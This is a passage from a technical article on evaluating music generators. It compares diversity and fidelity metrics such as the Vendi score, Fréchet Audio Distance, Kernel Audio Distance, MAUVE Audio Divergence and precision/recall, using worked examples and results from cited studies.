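These are constructed cases, but Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, a systematic comparison of 21 measures. They built series of 10,000-item datasets, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the ordinary Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order and beat average pairwise distance on all three kinds of change. The best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance at all, although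 it did better with some other text encoders.

No measure in that comparison responded to only one kind of change. If a music generator's Vendi score falls after tuning, the generator may have lost some genres, it may be producing one of them more often, or the genres may have become more similar to each other, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The Vendi score can also fall when items become less similar. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, argue that a diversity measure should rise whenever some items move apart and no others move closer. In their example of three points on a circle, moving one point away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

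For example, if clip 1 has a similarity of 0.7 with both clip 2 and clip 3, and those two have a similarity of 0.1 with each other, the score is 2.01. If only the similarity between clips 2 and 3 changes, falling to 0, the score drops to 1.93 because clip 1 is now almost exactly a blend of the other two and adds hardly any direction of its own. The score measures the number of independent directions, which isn't always what a listener would mean by variety.

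With cosine similarity, two clips with opposite embeddings get a Vendi score of 1, the same as two duplicates, even though they are as far apart as cosine distance allows. This happens because reversing the direction of an embedding leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Avoiding negative similarities doesn't solve the wider problem of the score moving in the wrong direction, which *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) also reports for a similarity function that is always positive.

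Average distance has a similar flaw. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that 16 points in a square have the greatest average distance when four sit in each corner. A generator rewarded for average distance, like the one Cideron and colleagues trained, could in principle earn a high reward with a few extreme clips. None of the measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined met all their requirements, and the two they constructed to do so are too slow to compute for practical use.

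### Effective rank

Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi score is the effective rank of $K$. Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in signal processing in 2007. It is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, rescaled to sum to 1. For a similarity table, the singular values are the eigenvalues, so the two definitions are the same.

The Vendi score and effective rank differ when someone computes effective rank from the embedding matrix, with one clip per row. The singular values of that matrix are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $K$, and taking square roots makes small values larger relative to big ones. For the ten clips at a cosine of 0.9, the effective rank is 5.81 and the Vendi score is 1.65.

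Subtracting the average embedding first, a common step in statistics, changes the result again. The effective rank of the covariance matrix is 9 for ten clips, whether their pairwise similarity is 0.9 or 0.5. Centring removes what the clips have in common, and rescaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1 then removes the size of their differences. This version would therefore miss a loss of diversity that shrank all the differences by the same proportion.

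### How many clips are enough

When the similarity is a cosine, the Vendi score can't grow with sample size beyond $d$, the number of dimensions in the embedding, because the embedding has only $d$ perpendicular directions. Evaluators can also get the same non-zero eigenvalues from a $d\times d$ matrix, so scoring a large set of clips takes little computation, whereas the full $n\times n$ calculation becomes impractical beyond a few tens of thousands of clips.

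Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, proved that a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough for the cosine version to settle. With photographs and an encoder that outputs 768 numbers, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. The Gaussian similarity, the other common choice, behaved differently:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)$$

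This function has no such limit on the number of directions, and the score was still rising considerably at 20,000 photographs. The function also requires choosing a bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how close two clips must be to count as similar. For the ten clips at a cosine of 0.9, with embeddings of length 1, changing only the bandwidth from 1 to 0.1 raises the score from 1.62 to 10.

Ospanov and Farnia's remedy is the truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and adds the same amount to each so that they again sum to 1. They proved that, for any similarity function, a number of samples proportional to $t$ is enough to estimate this score. With $t=10{,}000$, the score settled shortly after 10,000 samples. Truncation also changes the quantity being measured, so truncated scores are comparable only at the same $t$. For example, keeping two eigenvalues of the ten-clip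 set changes them from 0.91 and 0.01 to 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the score from 1.65 to 1.22.

Another option is to raise the order, because scores of order 2 and above converge for every similarity function as the number of clips $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. When every pair of clips has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the order-2 score is 1.21 for ten clips and 1.23 for a hundred, while the ordinary score rises from 1.65 to 2.18. However, order 2 gives rare kinds of clip even less weight than the ordinary score does.

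The discussion so far concerns pooled samples. Tests of within-prompt diversity often have only about a dozen clips per prompt, far too few for the score to converge, so they need equal sample sizes and reliable error bars. The usual way to get error bars, the bootstrap, redraws the sample with replacement, which creates duplicates that lower the score. A hundred unrelated clips have an order-2 score of 100, but a bootstrap sample of them scores only about 50.

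*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) avoided the bootstrap for this reason when it measured the variety of 73 websites. The order-2 score was 12.0, and repeated samples of 66 sites without replacement gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8. A jackknife, which leaves out one site at a time and scales up the variation, gave a wider 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0. With so few items, a difference of one or two effective items between generators could easily be chance. The score also depended on how much of each page the researchers included, rising to 16.3 when they used only the top. Embedding only the first seconds of each clip could shift a music score in a similar way.

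The encoder affects the scale even more. In *Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space*, Ba, Abolhasani and Pan (2025) scored sets of 500 texts chosen to be close together, far apart or random, and got 1.143, 1.160 and 1.151. The order is sensible, but the scores span less than 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 500. A set of that size would score about 1.15 if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.988. By contrast, in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) measured 16 images per prompt or class with an image encoder built to detect copies, and ordinary generators scored between 12 and 14 out of 16. An effective number of 1.15 may therefore mean that the encoder assigns high similarity to everything, as some audio encoders do, rather than that the set contains barely more than one distinct item.

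### Removing the variety that prompts supply

If clips for different prompts are completely dissimilar, the pooled score is the effective number of prompts multiplied by a typical score within a prompt. For example, 50 equally common prompts that each score 3 give a pooled score of 150. A model that returns one fixed clip for each of 150 equally common prompts would also score 150. Stein and colleagues found this problem in an image generator, where guidance raised the overall score but made pictures of the same class more alike.

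The simplest solution is to score the clips for each prompt separately and average the results, as Li and colleagues do. It requires several clips per prompt. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, offer a version that doesn't. It uses a second similarity table, $K_T$, for the prompts, alongside the table $K_X$ for the outputs. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a joint table, in which two items are similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are. With $H$ for the entropy of the eigenvalues,

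$$\text{Conditional-Vendi}=\exp\!\Big(H\big(\tfrac1n K_X\odot K_T\big)-H\big(\tfrac1n K_T\big)\Big)$$

The Conditional-Vendi score is the effective number of prompt-output combinations divided by the effective number of prompts. Dividing the ordinary Vendi score by the Conditional-Vendi score gives Information-Vendi, which measures how strongly the outputs depend on the prompts.

The three models from the previous section show what each part measures: Model A has one fixed clip per prompt, Model B ignores the prompt, and Model C has two clips per prompt. If the text encoder treats the two prompts as unrelated, large samples give these scores:

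| | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model C | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Models A and C follow the prompt equally well and have the same Information-Vendi. Multiplying instead of adding removes the penalty that the cosine-distance split gave Model C for its variety.

Jalali and colleagues tested the conditional Vendi score on pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts asked only for "an animal", so the generator supplied the variety, while the other set named the animal each time. The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both cases, but the conditional score rose clearly only when the prompts did not name the animal. On stories written by a language model, the conditional score rose from 45.4 to 49.6 as the temperature increased from 0.4 to 1.3. They also tested video and image captions,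 but not music.

The conditional score depends on how the text encoder compares prompts. If the encoder assigned a similarity of 0 to every pair of different prompts, a test with one clip per prompt would give a conditional score of exactly 1, whatever the clips were like. If it treated all prompts as identical, the conditional score would equal the ordinary one.

Realistic cases fall in between, and there the formula can overstate a model's diversity. Suppose "sad piano waltz" and "sad piano ballad" have a similarity of 0.9, and a model returns one fixed clip for each, with the two clips unrelated. The model has no randomness, so the correct score is 1. The formula gives 2 divided by 1.22, or 1.64, because it counts a difference caused by the prompts as diversity in the model. Generating clips from several seeds for each prompt avoids this. If each prompt has the same number of clips and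 the evaluator treats different prompts as unrelated, the conditional score is exactly the geometric mean of the separate scores for each prompt.

The conditional score also needs many samples to converge. The joint table has as many possible directions as the product of the two embedding sizes, about 260,000 for two encoders with 512 numbers each. In Jalali and colleagues' tests, the score hadn't converged by 25,000 samples, the most they could compute. A truncated version with $t=10{,}000$ and an order-2 version both converged before 15,000. Repeated seeds therefore suit small music tests better.

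### Does it measure diversity alone?

The Vendi score uses no reference set and no judgment of quality. It is therefore useful when no suitable collection of human music exists, and it does not penalise a generator merely for departing from one. However, it cannot distinguish a new musical idea from a fault.

Broken clips can raise or lower the Vendi score, depending on the encoder and on how many clips fail. In the example of ten clips with a pairwise cosine of 0.9, the score is 1.65. If three of those clips are bursts of noise and the encoder makes each burst orthogonal to every other clip, the score rises to 3.50. If the encoder instead gives the three bursts the same embedding, still orthogonal to the other seven clips, the score is 2.52. If all ten clips fail in the same way, the score falls to 1.

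Li and colleagues' tests on image generators show this in practice. They tried CADS, a method that weakens the prompt or class signal early in sampling. On one model, it raised the average Vendi score from 13.5 to 15.0 out of 16, while the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 88% to 75%. On another, the score dropped from 12.2 to 8.3 as the match to the prompt collapsed. The score alone can also miss unusable output. A different sampling method added so much noise that Li and colleagues called its images unusable, yet on the first model the score fell only from 13.5 to 13.2.

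Friedman and Dieng anticipated the objection that the Vendi score ignores quality and said that it should accompany a quality metric. Pasarkar and Dieng gave the same advice. This answers the objection but leaves open how to combine the two numbers.

One proposal, used in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), is to multiply the Vendi score by the set's average quality. This doesn't reliably penalise faults. If good clips have a quality of 1 and noise has a quality of 0, the set with three bursts of noise scores 3.50 × 0.7 = 2.45, which is still higher than the intact set's 1.65.

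Removing the failures before measuring works better. The seven good clips score 1.56, slightly less than the original ten because the sample is smaller. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should generate clips until each model has the same number that pass, and also report the pass rate. Some evidence suggests that the score works well on sets screened this way. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators confirmed that written research proposals were coherent, on topic and plausible, then judged which sets were more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with the majority 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures. For music, the screening has to catch glitches, noise and clips that ignore the prompt, because the Vendi score may count any of them as variety.

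## Fréchet Audio Distance and why one number mixes quality with variety

The Vendi score doesn't use human music for comparison, so it can't show whether a generator's variety is musical. Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), by contrast, measures how far a set of generated clips, as a group, is from a reference set. A lower score means a closer match. Modrzejewski and colleagues say FAD has been the default automatic metric for most of the period since early 2023.

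Google researchers designed FAD for the narrower task of evaluating algorithms that improve the sound of existing music. *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* reports a high correlation with human judgments in a study with 69,000 pairwise comparisons of audio clips. An enhancement algorithm starts with existing music, so the distance between its output and clean recordings mostly reflects sound quality. A generator's output can differ from human music in quality, variety or both, and FAD combines these differences into one number.

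### Two terms in one sum

FAD summarises each set of embeddings by two things. The mean $m$ is the average embedding. The covariance $S$ is a square table that holds the variance of each entry of the embedding on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how strongly each pair of entries varies together. With $r$ for the reference set and $g$ for the generated clips,

$$\mathrm{FAD}=\|m_r-m_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(S_r+S_g-2\,(S_rS_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

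The mean term is the squared distance between the centres of the two sets. It grows when the generated clips share something the reference lacks, such as a hiss or a bias toward one genre. The covariance term compares the spreads of the two sets. $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal of a matrix, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The minus sign makes the term zero when the two covariances match.

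If both sets followed Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, FAD would be the smallest average squared distance points would have to move to turn one set into the other.

*SsgCaps* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing sound-scene generators, treats FAD's mean term as a measure of fit to the domain and its covariance term as a measure of diversity. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025), however, notes that the image score FAD is based on covers diversity only implicitly and does not separate it from quality.

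An embedding with a single number shows what goes wrong. The formula then reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{FAD}=(m_r-m_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$$

Suppose the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Model | Mean | Deviation | Mean term | Covariance term | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
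| Narrowed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Too spread out | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three models have an FAD of 0.25. The shifted model has the right amount of variety but is centered in the wrong place, the narrowed one has lost half its spread, and the last one varies too much. Preference tuning could remove the shift and halve the spread at the same time without changing FAD.

### What the separate terms recover

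Reporting the two terms separately distinguishes the shifted model from the others, but it doesn't distinguish the narrowed model from the one that is too spread out, because squaring removes the sign of the difference. Evaluators can recover the sign by comparing the total variances, $\mathrm{Tr}(S_g)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(S_r)$. In the example, $\mathrm{Tr}(S_g)$ is 0.25 for the narrowed model and 2.25 for the model that is too spread out, while $\mathrm{Tr}(S_r)$ is 1. If the embeddings have length 1, the total variance equals $1-\|m\|^2$, which is the pooled spread from the section on diversity within and across prompts. FAD software already computes this diversity measure but prints only the total score that includes it.

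Total variance can still match the reference when the spread is in the wrong directions. Suppose the reference has a standard deviation of 1 along a direction that follows genre and 0.5 along one that follows recording noise. A model with these two numbers swapped has the same total variance, 1.25, but varies less in genre and more in noise. Its covariance term is 0.5. A model with deviations of 0.5 and 0 has lost variety in both directions, and its covariance term is also 0.5. Only the variances along each direction show which fault is present.

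Worse, the Gaussian assumption can hide extreme repetition. A model that alternates between two clips, one at −1 and one at +1, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its FAD against the one-dimensional reference is exactly 0. This is also possible in more dimensions. VGGish, the encoder FAD originally used, outputs 128 numbers, and 129 suitably placed points can match any mean and covariance in that space. No real generator would land on those points by accident, but a low FAD can't rule out heavy repetition.

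Real embeddings depart from the Gaussian assumption. *KAD* (Chung, Eu and colleagues, 2025) plotted VGGish embeddings of Clotho, a captioned collection of recorded sounds, beside random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The real embeddings formed a complex shape that the Gaussian draws did not reproduce.

Many implementations compute FAD on short frames instead of whole clips. VGGish produces one embedding for every 0.96 seconds, so the covariance mixes variation within each clip with variation between clips. Suppose the reference frames have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is within clips and 0.6 is between them. A model that always returns the same typical clip, centred on the reference mean, still has a variance of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so its FAD is only 0.14. That is lower than the 0.25 for the shifted model, which has lost no variety. If each clip's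 embeddings were averaged into one, the reference variance would be 0.6, the collapsed model's variance would be zero, and its FAD would be 0.6.

### Small samples look narrow

FAD comes out too high when the sample is small, even for a perfect model. The sample mean differs slightly from the true mean, and squaring makes that difference positive whether the sample mean is too high or too low. In one dimension, this adds $s_g^2/n$ to the expected mean term, where $n$ is the number of clips.

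Small samples also distort the covariance term. A hundred clips can vary in at most 99 directions, so with one 512-number embedding per clip, the estimated covariance has no variance in the other 413. A small sample therefore looks like the output of a model that has lost variety. Comparing 2,000 clips from an untuned model with 200 from a tuned one may show a diversity loss that comes from the sample sizes.

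In *Frechet Music Distance*, Retkowski, Stępniak and Modrzejewski (2024) applied the same formula to written scores instead of recordings. They compared MAESTRO, a collection of 1,276 virtuoso piano performances, with random samples of itself, so there was no real difference to measure. The distance was 0.28 for samples of 1,000 pieces, 1.62 for 500 and 11.14 for 100. The 0.28 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a sample of 1,000 contains much of the collection. When they did the same with MidiCaps, a far larger and more varied collection, the distance was 12.15 for a sample of 1,000 pieces and 1.15 for 10,000.

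The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, which makes a correction possible. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, compute FAD at several sample sizes, fit a straight line and read off the value for an infinite sample:

$$\mathrm{FAD}_N\approx\mathrm{FAD}_\infty+\frac{b}{N}$$

If a model scores 5.0 with 500 embeddings and 4.5 with 1,000, the line gives $b=500$ and a corrected score of 4.0. A second model that scores 4.8 and 4.6 at the same sample sizes has a corrected score of 4.4. It ranks ahead of the first model at 500 embeddings but behind it at 1,000. Gui and colleagues found that $b$ varies between generators and encoders, so equal sample sizes don't guarantee a fair ranking.

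Their procedure draws frames from the test set with replacement, which leaves part of the bias. As the number of draws grows, the score approaches the value for those particular clips, not the value for unlimited output from the model. Drawing subsets of whole clips without replacement avoids this problem because each subset is a fair sample of the model's output. Either way, the correction applies to the sum, so a corrected FAD still mixes quality with variety.

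### The reference set decides what counts as a fault

FAD measures quality only if the reference set is good. In MusicCaps, the most common reference set, some entries are tutorials about music rather than music. Gui and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract information about recording quality from the MusicCaps captions. It labelled 39% of the recordings as low quality and 1% as high, while most captions contained no information about quality. A generator that learns to produce cleaner sound can therefore move away from MusicCaps and receive a worse FAD.

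The breadth of the reference set matters as much for variety. Gui and colleagues assembled two alternatives. FMA-Pop has 4,230 songs, chosen by popularity from each of 163 genres, and MusCC has 289 professionally mixed songs, mostly Western pop and rock. Using one encoder, they found that the five recordings closest to MusCC were all pop or rock, while the five closest to FMA-Pop included jazz and Latin music. A generator that made only rock would therefore look less limited when compared with MusCC.

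Retkowski and colleagues show the effect with two models trained on the same folk tunes. FolkRNN generated tunes only in C major, while a small GPT-2 model used all four musical modes in the collection. Against the full collection, FolkRNN scored 105.1 and GPT-2 scored 18.0. Against only the C major tunes, FolkRNN improved to 83.4 and GPT-2 worsened to 33.1, though neither model had changed. With the narrower reference, one kind of variety that FolkRNN lacked no longer hurt its score, and having that variety hurt GPT-2's. On two other versions of the measure, however, GPT-2's score hardly changed.

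Prompts can cause a similar mismatch. If every test prompt asks for workout music, a model that follows the prompts should produce less varied output than a reference set that covers all genres, and the covariance term penalizes the model for this. Taking the prompts from the reference set's captions avoids the problem.

### One song at a time

Gui and colleagues also calculate FAD for single songs by comparing one song's frames with those of the whole reference set. This gives each clip a score, which helps find outliers. In a listening test, ten people rated 300 ten-second excerpts, some human-made and some generated, for acoustic and musical quality. With a suitable encoder, excerpts with a lower per-song FAD tended to get better ratings.

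Retkowski and colleagues used the idea to clean a dataset. Five musicians listened to ten random pieces labeled classical piano in MidiCaps and agreed that only one clearly was. When the ten pieces came from the 5% closest to MAESTRO, the musicians accepted all of them as classical piano.

Per-song FAD, like any score computed on single clips, doesn't measure variety across a model's outputs, because repeating a good song doesn't worsen the average. Its covariance term compares variation within one song with variation across a whole collection. In the one-dimensional case with a reference standard deviation of 1, a song whose mean matches the reference but whose frames have a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.25, while a medley of every genre could score 0. A ten-second excerpt also gives only about ten VGGish frames, too few to estimate a covariance in 128 dimensions. Choosing training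 clips by their low per-song FAD could reduce variety, because it favours songs near the centre of the reference.

### Kernel Audio Distance

Chung and colleagues proposed Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) to remove the Gaussian assumption and the sample-size bias. It compares clips in pairs, using the Gaussian similarity $k$ introduced with the Vendi score. For $n$ reference clips $x_i$ and $m$ generated clips $y_j$,

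$$\mathrm{KAD}=100\left[\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{nm}\right]$$

The three fractions are the average similarity within the reference set, the average similarity within the generated set, and twice the average similarity between the two sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, the fractions cancel on average. The bandwidth $\sigma$ is the median distance between reference clips, and the factor of 100 only makes the numbers easier to read. Leaving out each clip's similarity with itself removes the bias, but it also means KAD can be slightly negative for two well-matched sets.

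For the one-dimensional reference, the median distance is 0.95. Large samples then give these values:

| Model | FAD | KAD | Average similarity of generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Shifted | 0.25 | 4.70 | 0.56 |
| Narrowed | 0.25 | 6.44 | 0.80 |
| Too spread out | 0.25 | 3.39 | 0.41 |
| Two clips, at −1 and +1 | 0 | 5.22 | 0.56 |

KAD detects the model that produces only two clips, which FAD scores as perfect. But KAD doesn't separate variety from quality. A shift of 0.59 with no change in spread scores 6.44, the same as the narrowed model.

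The last column does much better on that point. It is one of the terms in KAD, and it depends only on how similar the generated clips are to each other. Evaluators who report it alongside the total can tell a shift in the output from a loss of variety, and a loss of variety from too much of it. Like every pairwise average, however, it can miss a lack of variety, and it gives the two-clip model almost the same value as the reference.

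Chung and colleagues tested how FAD and KAD converge as the sample grows, using 100 to 3,839 clips from the text-to-audio model AudioLDM. FAD's error halved each time the sample doubled, while KAD stayed near its final value at every size. KAD varied more between samples when they were small, so it still needs error bars even though it is unbiased.

Across nine sound-effect generators, KAD had a rank correlation of 0.93 with listeners' ratings and FAD had 0.80, each with its best encoder. The listeners rated audio quality, and the sounds weren't music, so this result doesn't show whether KAD detects a loss of musical variety.

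### MAUVE Audio Divergence

MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) replaces distances with counts. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) adapted it from a measure for written text. They chose it after a study with artificially degraded music, which the next section covers.

The calculation starts with one MERT embedding per clip. K-means clustering then divides the embedding space into regions by repeatedly assigning each clip to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its clips. The share of each set's clips in each region gives two histograms, $P$ for the reference set and $Q$ for the generated set.

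MAUVE compares both histograms with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each mixture gives a point on a curve:

$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

The constant $c$ is usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve, and MAD is $-\ln(\text{area})$. When the histograms are identical, the MAUVE score is 1 and MAD is 0. MAD grows as they diverge.

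The two coordinates respond to different faults. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)$ grows when the model generates clips in regions where the reference has few, as it would if it produced noise. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)$ grows when the reference contains music that the model rarely generates. The curve therefore shows poor fit and missing variety separately, but the area under it combines them into one number.

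MAD can give the same score to a model that has lost half its variety and to one that has added noise. Suppose the reference fills two clusters equally and the model fills only one of them. The area under the curve is 0.277 and MAD is 1.28. If instead the reference fills one cluster and the model splits its output equally between that cluster and a cluster of noise, the two histograms swap places, the curve is mirrored, and MAD is again 1.28.

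Clustering also hides differences between clips in the same cluster. A model that repeated a single clip for each cluster, in the right proportions, would have a MAD of 0. Using more clusters would capture finer differences but would require more clips.

Huang and colleagues ranked seven music generators by MAD and by FAD, then compared each ranking with people's choices between pairs of clips. The rank correlation was 0.62 for MAD and 0.14 for FAD. With only seven generators, the MAD correlation has a p-value of 0.07. Listeners judged two clips at a time, so the test couldn't show whether either measure detects repetition across a generator's output.

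### FAD after preference tuning

The MR-FlowDPO experiments show how hard FAD is to interpret on its own. Ziv and colleagues tuned two music generators, with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, on pairs built from automatic scores. They evaluated both on MusicCaps and on 1,000 held-out instrumental tracks from a high-quality collection. The production quality scores below are automatic and range from 1 to 10.

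| Generator and test set | FAD before | FAD after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, held-out tracks | 0.78 | 1.76 | 7.58 | 8.26 |
| 1B, held-out tracks | 1.73 | 2.73 | 7.34 | 8.29 |
| 400M, MusicCaps | 2.70 | 6.47 | 7.08 | 8.10 |
| 1B, MusicCaps | 4.96 | 11.26 | 7.13 | 8.26 |

FAD rose in every case while the quality score improved. Human raters agreed with the quality score. On 100 prompts with five ratings each, they preferred the tuned 400M model overall to its untuned version by a net 25 ± 12 percentage points. Ziv and colleagues introduce FAD as a perceptual measure of audio quality, but its rise here wrongly indicated that quality had fallen.

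The rise could come from a shift towards cleaner sound, a loss of variety, or both. A shift towards cleaner sound is plausible for MusicCaps, where many recordings sound poor. It is a less convincing explanation for the held-out tracks, which Ziv and colleagues describe as high quality, although a model's output can also be more polished than professional music.

The way the tuned model is prompted also suggests a shift. It receives a line of text before each prompt stating the desired scores, which are always exceptionally high at generation time. A 400M model trained with such lines but without preference tuning had similar production quality to the tuned model and a higher FAD on MusicCaps (8.73 compared with 6.47). Asking for high scores can therefore move the output a long way without any preference pairs. But using the same request every time could also make the clips more alike, so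 the result doesn't rule out narrowing. The text line also doesn't explain the whole change, since tuning without it still raised FAD on the held-out tracks from 0.78 to 2.10.

Better quality didn't always bring a higher FAD. When Ziv and colleagues dropped the rule that the preferred clip must win on all three scores, FAD ended at 0.76 and production quality at 7.99. Tuning on 32,000 human-labelled pairs gave 0.82 and 7.80. A separate series without the rule trained for twice as long, and its FAD ended between 1.16 and 1.52. The choice of pairs and the length of training evidently affect how far the output moves, and may also affect how much variety is lost.

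None of the result tables includes a measure of diversity. Adding one would take little extra work, because FAD's mean and covariance terms and the total variance can all be computed from the embeddings already used for each score. Generating clips from several seeds per prompt would also make it possible to measure within-prompt diversity, which FAD on pooled clips cannot measure.

### Selecting the best of 32 clips

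Kim, Lee and colleagues (*TuneJury*, 2026) did check diversity when a divergence rose. They trained the TuneJury reward model on about 17,500 human-rated pairs. In one experiment, they left four generators unchanged and only selected among their outputs. For each of 100 prompts, they generated $N$ clips with different seeds and kept the one with the highest reward. They then compared the 100 selected clips with 706 human recordings, and repeated this for $N$ from 1 to 32.

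Reward rose with $N$ for every generator. MAD behaved less regularly:

| Generator | MAD, N = 1 | Lowest MAD | MAD, N = 32 | Average cosine distance, N = 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-medium | 1.35 | 1.22 (N = 32) | 1.22 | within 10% |
| MusicGen-large | 0.77 | 0.72 (N = 32) | 0.72 | within 10% |
| AudioLDM2-music | 2.28 | 0.84 (N = 8) | 1.25 | 0.151 to 0.209 |
| ACE-Step v1.5 Turbo | 4.96 | 2.36 (N = 16) | 2.83 | 0.092 to 0.153 |

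For AudioLDM2 and ACE-Step, MAD fell and then rose, but stayed below its starting level. To check whether the late rise meant that the winners had become more alike, Kim and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between the MERT embeddings of the 100 winners. The distance increased by 39% and 66% from $N=1$ to $N=32$, so they concluded that the late rise was drift away from the reference, not collapse.

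The check rules out an overall narrowing of the winners relative to unselected clips. It is weaker evidence about the late rise, because the two distances come from the ends of the range and the rise began at $N=8$ or $N=16$. The rise may not need an explanation, since it amounts to only 0.42 and 0.47, while MAD for ACE-Step dropped by 1.60 between $N=8$ and $N=16$, and the results have no error bars. For MusicGen-medium, FAD on the same encoder rose from 3.88 to 4.60 as MAD fell.

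The experiment also keeps only the best clip for each prompt, so the distances measure spread across prompts and could have missed a collapse in diversity within each prompt. A generator might answer the workout prompt with a guitar solo half the time and techno half the time, while the reward always ranks techno higher. The best of 32 clips is then a guitar solo only if all 32 are, which happens about once in four billion attempts, so a user who repeats the prompt would almost always get techno. Meanwhile, the best clips for different prompts may move further apart because they fit their prompts better. The match to the text did improve for both generators whose spread grew.

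Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller generator, FluxAudio-S, on its own best clips. In each round, they generated 900 clips and trained the model on the 90 with the highest rewards. After one round at the lowest learning rate, MAD had risen from 1.76 to 2.05 and the average reward had improved from −0.26 to −0.10. After three rounds, MAD was 2.74 and the reward had fallen to −0.43, below its starting point. The researchers describe the fine-tuned model as narrower, which would fit training on a tenth of its own output. But their table for these rounds includes no measure of spread, only reward, MAD and text match, so the narrowing is an inference.

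## Precision, recall, density and coverage

FAD, KAD and MAD each reduce the comparison with human music to one number, while precision and recall split it into two. Precision is the share of generated clips that lie among the reference clips, so it should fall when clips don't sound like real music. Recall is the share of reference clips that lie among the generated ones, so it should fall when the generator leaves out kinds of music. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced density and coverage, variants of this pair designed to be less sensitive to outliers.

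Precision, recall, density and coverage use the same embeddings as FAD, but they count how many clips in one set have close neighbours in the other instead of comparing the sets' means and covariances.

### Balls around clips

To decide whether a clip lies "among" others, evaluators draw a ball around every clip, reaching as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set. A clip in a crowded region gets a small ball, and an isolated clip gets a large one. With reference clips $x_1,\dots,x_N$, generated clips $y_1,\dots,y_M$, and $B(\cdot)$ for the ball around a clip,

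$$\begin{aligned}
\text{precision}&=\frac1M\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\big[y_j\text{ is in at least one }B(x_i)\big]\\
\text{recall}&=\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[x_i\text{ is in at least one }B(y_j)\big]\\
\text{density}&=\frac1{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[y_j\in B(x_i)\big]\\
\text{coverage}&=\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[B(x_i)\text{ contains at least one }y_j\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Density counts every reference ball that a generated clip falls into, so it can exceed 1. Recall and coverage both measure a share of the reference set, but recall uses balls around the generated clips and coverage uses balls around the reference clips.

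Suppose each clip's embedding is a single number and the reference clips lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13. They form two groups, which could be two genres. With $k=1$, every reference ball has a radius of 1. The table gives the scores for five generators.

| Generated clips | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same four and one at 100 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
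| The same four, each made twice | 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −4, 6, 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first generator makes convincing music in only one of the two genres. Its first three clips each fall inside two reference balls and the fourth falls inside one, so density is 7/4. Recall and coverage both correctly show that the generator misses half of the reference set.

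In the second row, the generator also makes one stray clip at 100, which could be a burst of noise. Its nearest neighbour is 96.5 away, so its ball contains the whole second genre and recall rises to 1. Coverage stays at 0.5 because the stray clip isn't inside any reference ball.

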